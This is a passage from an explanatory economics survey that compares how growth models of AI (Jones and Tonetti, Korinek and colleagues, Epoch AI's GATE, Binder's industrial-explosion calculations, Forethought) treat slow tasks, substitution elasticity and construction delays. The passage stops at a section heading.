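*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), a chapter from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, divides research into four successive stages. A team finds a question, has an idea, designs something to try and tests it. The running example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. The model calculates the productivity of science by multiplying four numbers, one for each stage. The design number is the chance that a proposed molecule passes its test, and the testing number is how many tests a scientist can run in a given period.

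AI helps most with design, where there can be more than 10^60 possible compounds and there is plenty of data on earlier successes. A team that tests one candidate at a time needs, on average, a number of tests equal to one divided by the success rate. When each test takes six months and one candidate in 20 works, the search lasts ten years on average. If AI raises the success rate to one in two, the average falls to one year. With perfect predictions, the search would still take six months. Better search can therefore save a great deal of waiting by avoiding failed tests, even though each test takes as long as before.

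Slow testing matters less in the chapter's equation than in its discussion. Since the four numbers multiply, doubling the success rate in design doubles productivity however slow the tests are. A weak stage lowers productivity but does not limit how far improvements in other stages can raise it, except that a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. Productivity here means discoveries per scientist. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the team always has enough people to run its tests, so faster testing leads to a smaller team rather than earlier discoveries.

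Their examples are better evidence that work piles up at the testing stage. GNoME, an AI system for finding new materials, picked out 380,000 crystals that should be stable, but chemists still have to make and examine any they want to use. After AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, became available, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions, according to a 2024 study by Cavalli. In medicine, regulation and clinical testing may become the bottleneck, according to the chapter.

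### How much research adds to growth

Slow research matters less for total growth if most growth has other sources. Epoch AI starts from official US figures for 1988 to 2022, when output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year. About half of that came from capital deepening, meaning more machines, buildings and other equipment per worker. Another 0.8 percentage points came from growth in total factor productivity, the part that more capital and labour do not explain. Private R&D accounted for about 0.2 points of this. Epoch AI adds another 0.2 points for public R&D, which is a smaller part of research spending but benefits more of the economy. Research as a whole then contributed about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour. The rest of the growth in total factor productivity came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

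This probably understates the role of research. Growth accounting attributes the growth from new machines to capital, even when firms bought them only because research had made them worthwhile. Epoch AI puts labour's weight in production at about 0.6. In a standard growth model with that weight, each percentage point of productivity growth adds about 1.7 points to growth in output per worker once investment has caught up. Research would then account for about 35 percent of past growth. If all productivity growth came from research, as some economists assume, the figure would be about 70 percent.

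If research became ten times as productive and nothing else changed, growth in output per hour would rise to about 5.5 percent a year on Epoch AI's accounting. It would rise to about 8 percent if the accounting also included the investment that research prompts, and to about 14 percent if research were the source of all productivity growth. None of these rates is explosive. Epoch AI expects AI to raise growth mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, which would let output grow through investment in more machines. If so, slow experiments would limit growth less than slow construction would.

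### When research feeds on its own results

All of these calculations leave out the feedback between research and the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around that feedback. Progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation that ignores bottlenecks, with AI doing all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output becomes infinite.

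The paper's finding that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks applies well to tasks that AI cannot yet do, but less well to waiting, because an automated experiment can take as long as one that people run. The model is also semi-endogenous, and the standard equation in such models allows progress at any speed, given enough research effort. The six-year figure therefore depends on the assumption that a round of research has no minimum length.

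Epoch AI doubts that the software loop could get very far by itself, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. The computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that they are linked. If computing power and ideas substitute for each other about as well as labour and capital do in US manufacturing, where one study put σ at 0.7, the loop would stop before software became ten times as efficient. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research. Ending a shortage of computing power would mean waiting for chip factories and data centres to be built.

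A minimum time for each doubling of technology would rule out a literal singularity, but not necessarily explosive growth. In the fastest case in the example of Trammell's model, the doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on. If no doubling could take less than three months, a thousandfold improvement would take 42 months instead of 24, and technology would still eventually grow sixteenfold every year. Growth of 30 percent a year requires a doubling only every 2.6 years, so a minimum of a few months, which seems plausible for software, would easily allow it. A minimum of three years would limit growth to about 26 percent a year, and research that depends on growing seasons or long trials could easily need longer, especially if each doubling takes several rounds.

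## What calibrated economic models of AI assume about slow activity

A growth forecast needs numbers for the slow share and the elasticity σ. Economists usually get them by calibration, choosing numbers that make a model reproduce known facts such as past growth. Jones and Tonetti count every task that people still perform as slow. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, count everything that AI does not do by 2030 as slow. In *GATE*, a task is slow until the world has enough computing power for an AI system that can do it.

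### Tasks that people still perform

Jones and Tonetti measure how automation contributed to past US growth and then project the process forward. In their model, machines improve quickly at a task once they take it over, while people improve slowly at the tasks they keep. They set σ at 0.3.

No official statistics record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and compiles reports, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector and to judge how far firms had automated each one at intervals of about a decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin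 of error. It does look rough in places. For example, in the prompt they published for car manufacturing, they ask about the fraction of farms that have automated a task, presumably a leftover from another sector.

These task shares are used to calculate where growth came from. Between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year and the effective productivity of labour by 2.3 percent. Automation contributed to the growth in labour productivity by leaving workers with fewer tasks, so that each remaining task got more labour. With σ at 0.3, this effect in the model is 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points a year, slightly more than the whole increase. All other sources, including people getting better at their tasks, therefore contributed −0.1 percent a year at most. The rest must have come from improvements in machines, and since only 35 percent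 of income went to capital, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

The calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. It also depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the machines' minimum lead would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

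Firms automate a task when a machine can do it for the same cost as a worker, so the gain comes only later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Changing σ to 0.1 lowers the estimate to 57 percent, and changing it to 0.5 raises it to 134 percent, meaning productivity would have fallen.

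### Why the acceleration is slow

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model for the forecast. New ideas improve machines, better machines raise output, and higher output pays for more research. Even with this feedback, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

People did only 19 percent of the tasks in 2023 but received 58 percent of the income. The model assumes that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. Faster machines cannot make up for this slow improvement, because at a low σ the tasks machines do become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending. Growth speeds up mainly as machines take over more tasks. If the share of tasks that people do kept falling at its past rate of 1.7 percent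 a year, it would take about 40 years to halve.

The forecast also includes a case in which machines can never do the last 3 percent of tasks, one in which they eventually do everything, and one in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth ends up very low in the first case and explosive in the second, but the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. At the past rate, people's share would take about 109 years to fall from 19 to 3 percent, so it hardly matters before then whether machines can do those last tasks.

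The speed at which machines improve affects growth much sooner. In another calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people improve. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

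Jones and Tonetti vary σ in their historical estimates and in calculations of one-off gains, but not in the forecast itself. The one-off gains respond strongly. If half of all paid work became infinitely productive, output would rise by less than 20 percent at σ = 0.3, by 50 percent at 0.5 and by 238 percent at 0.75. For long-run growth, their approximate formula for the strength of the feedback gives some idea:

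Φ = (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

Here x is the share of remaining tasks that firms automate each year, 0.5 percent is people's own improvement, and 3 percent is the economy's total growth rate at the start. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ (phi) is below one and explodes if it is above one. The table applies the formula to other values.

| σ | Φ at the estimated automation rate of 1.7% | Φ at half that rate |
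|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.73 |

The value in the main calibration is 0.95, which implies that income per person eventually grows by 19 percent a year. Halving the automation rate would reduce long-run growth to about 1.3 percent a year, lower than today's rate. The model's long-run growth therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely.

The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive to σ. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a set of slides from January, presented an earlier version with a σ of 0.5 and a Φ of 1.4. With those values, growth eventually exploded, but output in 2060 was only 19 percent above its trend, compared with 13 percent in the March version. Other settings also changed between the two drafts, so the difference is not due to σ alone.

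### AI's share of tasks in 2030

Anthropic's three growth scenarios come from a paper by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. The scenarios have no probabilities attached. Jones, who also worked with Tonetti, is a coauthor, but here σ is 0.5, a value that originally comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations.

The model divides work into cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, and all others. AI affects only the cognitive ones, which employ 62 percent of workers. In mid-2026 AI could affect an estimated 14 percent of all tasks, based on records of how people in each occupation use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Korinek and colleagues draw on surveys of firms to assume that AI did 10 percent of the work on those tasks. The values for 2030 are assumptions, partly guided by expert ratings of what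 AI could do.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks that AI does | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all task instances AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

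A task instance is a single performance of a task, such as one contract review. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks and does 40 percent of the work on them, so it performs 12 percent of all instances. The cost of each instance AI performs falls by about 36 percent, or 0.45 in natural logarithms. Labour receives 60 percent of income, so productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent. The exact solution is 2.9 percent.

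GDP rises by much more than productivity because automation also makes it worthwhile to build more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends 13.8 percent larger than without AI, and this extra capital accounts for about two thirds of the rise in GDP. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends 56 percent larger. These forecasts therefore depend on how quickly the economy can add chips, data centres and other equipment.

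### How easily the economy adds capital

Korinek and colleagues represent the time needed to build up capital with an elasticity of capital supply of 3, meaning that the capital stock is 3 percent larger for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. They started from a long-run estimate of about 6 and halved it because saving takes time. They still consider 3 fairly high for a five-year period, but justify it by saying that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. The model does not distinguish that equipment from other capital, such as power stations or warehouses, which may take longer to build.

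The paper tests other values of the elasticity.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP gain, substantial scenario | 6.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| GDP gain, extreme scenario | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Extra capital, extreme scenario | 33.5% | 56.3% | 67.1% | 82.2% |

Reducing the elasticity from 3 to 1 removes about a third of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario. This is the closest the paper comes to testing the effect of slow construction, but the model runs month by month, and even at the lowest elasticity the capital stock responds to a higher rental price within the same month.

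The growth curves in the extreme scenario imply that AI performs about 7 percent of task instances at the start of 2028 and 30 percent two years later. If a data centre takes two years to build, an owner who wants it ready for January 2030 would have to order it in January 2028, when AI is doing only about a quarter as much work. Investors who foresaw the increase could still have the buildings ready in time, but those who waited for rental prices to rise would be about two years late.

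The paper does not vary σ, but as an illustration, its equations can be solved for other values if everyone who wants a job has one. In the substantial scenario, GDP then ends about 9 percent above its no-AI path whether σ is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. In the extreme scenario, the gain ranges from 42 to 47 percent. These gains are higher than the published ones because they leave out unemployment. AI's share of the work has a much larger effect. If AI performs 30 percent of task instances in the substantial scenario instead of 12 percent, with everything else unchanged, the gain rises from about 9 percent to about 25 percent.

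The elasticity has so little effect because the scenarios end in 2030. By then AI has made a limited part of the economy more productive by a limited amount, so output is still far below the limit that slow tasks would eventually impose. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots, which could speed up physical work after that year.

### Why research adds so little by 2030

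AI also speeds up research in these scenarios. But even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas, which is the model's measure of technology, ends only 0.6 percent above its no-AI path. Korinek and colleagues explain that physical tasks still hold research back. But in their model, physical work limits research only by limiting GDP, because the model has no separate list of research tasks and gives research the same share of GDP with or without AI. Research input therefore rises by 32 percent, the same as GDP.

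Diminishing returns reduce the effect further. In this version of the research equation, doubling research input doubles the growth rate of ideas, but each 1 percent added to the stock of ideas makes further growth about 2.9 percent harder. A permanent 32 percent increase in research input would therefore raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent in the long run.

The gap between 10 percent and 0.6 percent comes from the short horizon. Without AI, the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 percent a year, so 32 percent more research initially raises that growth rate by about half a percentage point. If research had been that much larger from mid-2026, the stock of ideas would be about 1.7 percent higher by 2030, but in the scenario most of the extra research comes near the end.

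The result also depends on tying research to GDP. If AI instead multiplied research input by ten from mid-2026, the same equation would put the stock of ideas about 36 percent above its no-AI path by 2030, because the equation has no experiments that take a fixed time. The paper's model also leaves out some feedback, since new ideas do not help AI take over more tasks and any gains from AI improving itself are already in the assumed productivity figures. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

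### GATE and the price of speed

Epoch AI's simulator GATE produces forecasts based on assumptions its users choose. It searches for the pattern of investment that would most benefit a typical household over time. Some of that investment goes into chips and AI research, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment.

Users of the model set how much computing power AI would need to do every task, and how far below that level AI starts to take over more work. Between those two levels, each tenfold increase in effective computing power, which includes software improvements, automates the same additional share of tasks. For example, if AI does 10 percent of tasks at the start and full automation is five tenfold increases away, each increase automates another 18 percent. The starting share is chosen so that the model matches current spending on computing. The slow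 share therefore falls to zero if computing power grows far enough.

In GATE, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is always below one, so tasks that have not yet been automated limit how much the automated ones can add to output. Users can let displaced workers move to the unautomated tasks, which raises the ceiling on output, or assume they stay out of work.

In GATE, the cost of new computing power rises more than proportionally with the speed at which the economy adds it. The model's cost formula uses an exponent above 2. The table illustrates the formula with an exponent of 3 and its other parameter set to one.

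| Computing power added per year, relative to the existing stock | Average cost per unit, relative to very slow expansion |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times |
| 300% | 7 times |
| 1,000% | 44 times |

One reason given for these steep costs is that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. But the formula represents that wait only as a cost, so a rich enough economy in GATE could add any amount of computing power this month. A real economy could not get chips this month from a factory it had just begun to build, however much it spent.

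GATE also has an optional input in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources. Like the land in Trammell and Korinek's model, it slows growth but does not cap output. If its weight in production is 0.1, each doubling of all the other inputs raises output by 87 percent. Such an input would poorly represent a necessary process that nothing else can replace.

Computing itself has a firm limit, because computers give off heat that the Earth has to shed. GATE sets this limit at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, which is what nearly 7 quadrillion of Nvidia's H100 AI chips could perform. The limit is so remote that it has little bearing on the next few decades.

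In GATE, the only frictions on expanding computing power are adjustment costs, the wearing out of chips and heat. The model has no permits or planning rules, and a single planner makes every investment decision, so no authority can hold up a data centre. GATE also leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI. Because it does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, plumbing can be automated in the model once computing power is large enough, without waiting for suitable robots to be developed.

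### What the slow shares measure

| Model | What is slow | Slow share | Source of the share | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks people still do | 19% of tasks, 58% of income in 2023 | ChatGPT for tasks, national accounts for income | 0.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues | Work AI does not do | 96%, 88% or 70% of task instances in 2030 | Usage data and surveys for 2026, assumptions for 2030 | 0.5 |
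| GATE | Tasks AI cannot yet do | Falls towards zero as computing power grows | Current computing spending and users' assumptions | Below 1 |

The first two rows differ less than they appear to. Jones and Tonetti count a task as automated if any machine does it, including tractors and welding robots. Korinek and colleagues count only what AI does, and they weight tasks by the wages employers paid for them before AI. Because they leave out work that machines already did, the 12 percent of task instances that AI does in the substantial scenario accounts for only about 7 percent of all spending, which makes the slow share about 93 percent.

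None of these figures is an estimate of the gated share, and none of the models has a separate parameter for time that cannot be shortened. Jones and Tonetti's prompt includes only tasks that people could in principle perform, so planting a seed counts as a task, but the months the seed takes to grow are not counted among the slow tasks.

Waiting may even be counted in the fast-improving part of Jones and Tonetti's model. Someone has to finance whisky while it ages or a ship while it is being built, and the return on that money counts as income from capital. In their forecast, machines improve at the same rate in every automated task, so a process that cannot go any faster would seem to improve along with computers.

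This mistake would not necessarily show up in historical data. Jones and Tonetti report that total factor productivity in US agriculture grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021, nearly three times as fast as in private business as a whole, even though crops still needed a season to grow.

The omission matters most for the fastest forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for investment delays, which assumes that growth comes from investment, gives a rough estimate of the effect. A typical delay of two years lowers annual growth from 2.5 percent to about 2.4 percent, but in the extreme scenario it lowers growth from 15.4 percent to about 12.4 percent.

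## Construction delays in calculations of maximum industrial growth

At least one growth calculation includes waiting time directly. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), published it in a series of posts in 2026. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (Binder, 2026) examines how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work but production methods otherwise stayed the same. Binder gives buildings and equipment delays measured in months or years, whereas Korinek and colleagues represent slow building only through the elasticity of capital supply.

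### How fast an economy could copy itself

A factory that makes the kind of machines it uses can grow by installing its own output. If it has $100 million of machines and they make $60 million of new ones a year, after replacing those that wear out, installing them all makes the factory grow at a rate of 0.6 a year. A whole economy is more complicated, because steel mills need electricity, power stations need steel, and both need buildings. The von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest rate at which all sectors can grow together if nothing is consumed and all output goes back into production. To reach it, the economy has to make goods in the right proportions, so that no sector runs short.

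Binder calculates this rate from US government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. He adds data on the buildings and equipment each sector uses and how quickly they wear out. In his calculation, robots costing $30,000 each and AI running in data centres replace the workers.

His growth rates compound continuously. A rate of 0.69 a year means output doubles every year, 0.59 means it grows 80 percent, and 0.95 means it grows 159 percent. The rates describe physical output, not GDP. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains that full automation would disrupt the prices on which GDP depends. The usual threshold of 30 percent growth is therefore only a rough comparison here.

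If factories run day and night, stopping only for maintenance and similar downtime, the maximum growth rate is 0.79 a year before accounting for any delays. Machinery would make up 17 percent of that economy's output, up from about 1 percent today, and construction nearly 20 percent, up from under 5 percent.

### What a delay costs

A half-finished building ties up steel, concrete and robot time that could be used to make more capital. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a two-year wait adds about 10 percent to the cost of a building. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year, the same resources could have multiplied almost fivefold in that time. Delays also slow growth, which lowers the cost of waiting, so Binder repeats the calculation until the two are consistent.

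Buildings and other structures make up about 49 percent, by value, of the capital that production requires. Binder uses one average delay for structures and another for all other capital. The table shows the resulting growth rates when factories run day and night.

| Average delay for equipment | No delay for structures | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
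| 1.2 months | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The average delay between spending a dollar on a project and opening it is about half the building time, because builders install the first materials at the start and the last ones just before the opening. A six-month average delay therefore means a project of about one year, and a two-year average means about four years.

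For the main results, Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. He also assumes a higher cost of mining to account for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. The last column of the next table shows a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week.

| Growth rate a year | Factories used as now | Day and night, with downtime | Every hour of the week |
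|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers included | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining more expensive | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays added | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Adding the delays lowers growth by 12 percent in the first column, 16 percent in the second and 21 percent in the third. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the same delays reduce growth more when growth would otherwise be faster.

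*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (Binder, 2026) explains this with an economy with only one kind of capital. If r is the growth rate without delays and T is the delay, growth g satisfies g × e^(gT) = r. When T equals 1/r, growth falls to 57 percent of r, slightly less than the 62 percent in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. Better machines raise growth much less when the delay is long. With a two-year delay, for instance, making capital four times as productive raises r from 1 to 4 a year but g only from 0.43 to 0.80.

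### Length of the wait and share of capital

A simplified version of Binder's calculation separates the effect of construction's share from the effect of building time:

g × [w × e^(gT) + (1 − w) × e^(gU)] = 0.788

Here w is construction's share of required capital, and T and U are the average delays, in years, for structures and equipment. The right-hand side is Binder's rate without delays. The formula includes depreciation only in that rate, and it keeps w fixed. With U at one month, it gives these illustrative growth rates.

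| Construction's share of capital | T = 6 months | T = 2 years | T = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

In the first row, the formula gives slightly lower rates than Binder's full model, whose rates are about 0.66 for a six-month delay and 0.48 for a two-year delay. If structures take two years on average to build, halving their share of capital raises growth from 0.45 to 0.53, while cutting the delay to six months with the share unchanged raises it to 0.65. The length of the construction delay therefore matters more than structures' share of capital.

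Part 1 concludes that no combination of resource limits and construction delays could bring growth down to what most economists predict. This conclusion holds fairly well for construction delays if the economy reinvests everything. Even a five-year average delay, which would mean ten-year projects, leaves growth at about 34 percent a year. But if people consume half of what is left after replacing worn-out capital, the simplified formula gives annual growth of 43 percent with a six-month delay, 33 percent with two years and 23 percent with five.

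A small share of capital can greatly reduce growth if its delay is long enough. If 2 percent of capital, taken from the equipment in the first cell of the table, has an average delay of ten years, growth falls from 0.65 to 0.39 a year. This is a larger drop than if the delay for all structures rose from six months to two years.

Timber raises a similar issue in Part 3. Binder gives forestry a delay of 90 days, which is enough to cut and mill standing trees. Replacing this with a one-year biological cycle shifts his fastest results, which also draw on production methods from as far back as 1947, by 0.15 to 0.45 a year. Most timber takes much longer than a year to grow. At a growth rate of 0.59, the economy would grow about 2.5 million-fold in the 25 years a tree might take to grow, so timber could hardly stay in use unless it came from existing forests. Whether this would limit growth depends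 on how easily builders could switch to steel or concrete, but Binder's main calculation keeps each sector's materials fixed.

### How far building times could fall

The fastest large industrial plants now take about six months to build. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut construction time to between three and six months. He uses an average delay of six months, which corresponds to a one-year project. This is more cautious than his own expectation, but it still requires the whole economy to build about as fast as the quicker factory projects do today.

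Data centres show a similar gap between record and typical building times. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, builders completed the Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, but similar projects more often take one to two years and the largest ones up to three. Goolsbee and Syverson find that the measured productivity of American construction has trended downward for decades. Shorter building times would therefore be a break with the past, though this doesn't show how fast robots could build.

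Part 3 replaces the two average delays with separate delays for each sector, based on the fastest times anyone has demonstrated. This gives growth of 0.68 a year, compared with 0.63 for a similar calculation with two delays. Binder leaves out order backlogs, which result from a shortage of throughput. A power transformer may arrive years after a customer orders it, but making one takes about three months, and more factories could shorten the queue. Leaving out backlogs removes many of the longest waits people complain about today.

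He also sets all regulatory time to zero. This may matter less than it seems on a steady growth path, since a firm that applies for a permit before buying materials ties up little capital, and it could apply years ahead for plants it expects to need. But this would work only if the firm knew far in advance what it wanted to build, and if officials could keep up with applications that doubled in number every year or so.

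The waits that Binder treats as fixed by physics or biology are mostly short. Precast concrete needs about two weeks to cure, and the cell cultures that produce biological drugs take 30 to 60 days. Furnace linings also have to cure, and chip factories need time to reduce the number of faulty chips they produce. If these are the main irreducible waits, most of the time now spent building a factory could in principle disappear. The 49 percent is the share of capital that consists of structures, however long they take to build, so it would then greatly overstate the share that requires a long wait nobody can shorten.

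The economy might also need fewer structures. Part 3 removes offices, shops and other facilities that exist only for people, which raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year in the sector-by-sector version. Buildings could also be cheaper and less durable. At very high growth rates, it makes little sense to pay extra for a factory that will last 30 years, because by then it would be a negligible part of the economy. After adding several such changes, some of them very uncertain, Binder's central estimate is a maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, at which output would double every four to eight months.

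### Automation and reinvestment

The calculation also requires nearly complete automation of industry, but AI wouldn't have to replace doctors or babysitters, because a self-copying industrial economy doesn't need their services. Binder argues that if people still had to do one industrial task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because people freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining ones. Moving workers would relieve a labour shortage, but it wouldn't help if the remaining tasks consisted of waiting. The same limitation applies to Erdil and Besiroglu's similar assumption.

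High reinvestment would be a large change as well. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder expects reinvestment to rise because, without a shortage of workers, new factories would pay for themselves quickly, and because firms and countries that consumed more would fall behind. He estimates that production would double every 20 months if half of output were invested. In Part 1's version with consumption, delays and factory use at present levels, the continuously compounded growth rate is 0.23 a year, or about 26 percent annually, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth even with full automation.

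A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because the input-output tables are good evidence of how much capital each sector uses but contain no information about whether people would reinvest most of their income or allow factories to be built in a few months.

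### The first few years

The von Neumann rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (Binder, 2026) starts with today's US economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but relatively little machinery, and calculates the fastest route to that mix that doesn't reduce consumption. Binder measures progress by energy production, because everything else needs energy and the energy sector is the slowest of the important sectors to expand.

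Delays matter much more during this transition. The table shows the time until energy production first doubles if the economy saves up to half of its output and factories run day and night. The annual growth rates follow from the doubling times.

| Average construction delay | Time to first doubling | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 31% |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 17% |
| 1 year | 5.8 years | 13% |

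A six-month delay adds 1.7 years to the first doubling because the economy has to build in several rounds. Before it can build new power stations, it needs more machinery to make their equipment, and before that it needs factories to make the machinery. Energy production over this period grows at close to the usual threshold without delays but well below it with them. With a six-month delay, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years, equivalent to growth of about 35 percent a year.

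These figures assume that full automation is possible from the start and that investors respond immediately. On the other hand, firms might build some of the necessary factories before AI made full automation possible, which would shorten the transition.

### Chip factories

Readers of Part 1 objected that the average delay might hide a more serious one. A robot economy needs advanced chips, which require very complex factories and lithography machines that are hard to make quickly. One reader thought that doubling this capacity every year with current technology could be difficult, and doubted that more spending could make up for the long lead times. The reader added that the limit might appear only after several doublings.

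Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a part of the physical capital to matter much, and that the economy could compensate for longer lead times by making the sector bigger. He also doubted that chips would be a bottleneck during the transition, but admitted that he had not looked into it in detail and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger sector of his model.

The simplified formula supports the reply for steady growth. If chip-making accounts for 2 percent of capital and has an average delay of three years, growth falls only from 0.65 to about 0.61 a year. Part 3 later added a separate start-up delay for chip factories and the roughly 90 days it takes to process an advanced wafer. However, Binder assumed that AI would cut such times to about a third.

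The reply is weaker for the transition, because a larger chip industry makes up for long lead times only if its expansion began years earlier. The first robots would have to depend on chip factories that already existed. Binder's transition model divides the economy into only 71 sectors, too few to show whether chipmaking would fall behind.

### Forethought's estimates and physical limits

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), presented as a rough research note, reaches similar numbers with simpler arithmetic. It estimates how long a population of robots would take to double if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

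One of Forethought's two estimates compares output with capital. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it has. Forethought reduces this to a year or less, because factories could run at night and AI might manage them two to four times as well. It treats building time as a small correction because very ambitious projects have finished complex factories in under a year. Binder's first table suggests that the correction is larger. A one-year project means an average delay of six months, which by itself lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.68 a year.

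The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which would cost much more. Forethought therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then lowers it to a year or less because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. Elsewhere the note describes the initial doubling time as "on the order of a few years", so neither estimate is precise.

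Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. It suggests days or weeks as the eventual limit on how quickly the number of robots could double, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

In its 2026 essay on AI futurism, Epoch AI accepts that examples like flies prove physical things can double very fast, but considers them weak evidence about machines. A fly grows from food that already contains many of the molecules it needs, whereas a robot factory needs mines, smelters and chip plants. Epoch AI would prefer engineering estimates like Binder's, which describes a minimal solar power system that could double in weeks if robot labour were abundant.

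A fast-growing power supply would not be enough for the whole economy to double in weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* (Binder, 2026) gives each sector a payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything used along the way. Each payback time caps total growth, and the essential sector with the longest payback time sets the lowest cap. At such speeds, even short physical waits matter a lot. If the economy doubled every two weeks, a concrete panel that took two weeks to cure would tie up resources that could otherwise have doubled.

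## Counting slow activity in the national accounts

Another way to estimate the gated share is to sort industries by the kind of wait they face and add up their shares of GDP. The adding is easy because official statistics measure each industry by its value added, which the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) defines as gross output minus the inputs an industry buys. A bakery that sells $100 of bread and spends $60 on flour and electricity adds $40. The sorting is harder because time, rules, land or politics can make an industry slow, and the accounts don't distinguish between these causes.

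### The sectors that sceptics name

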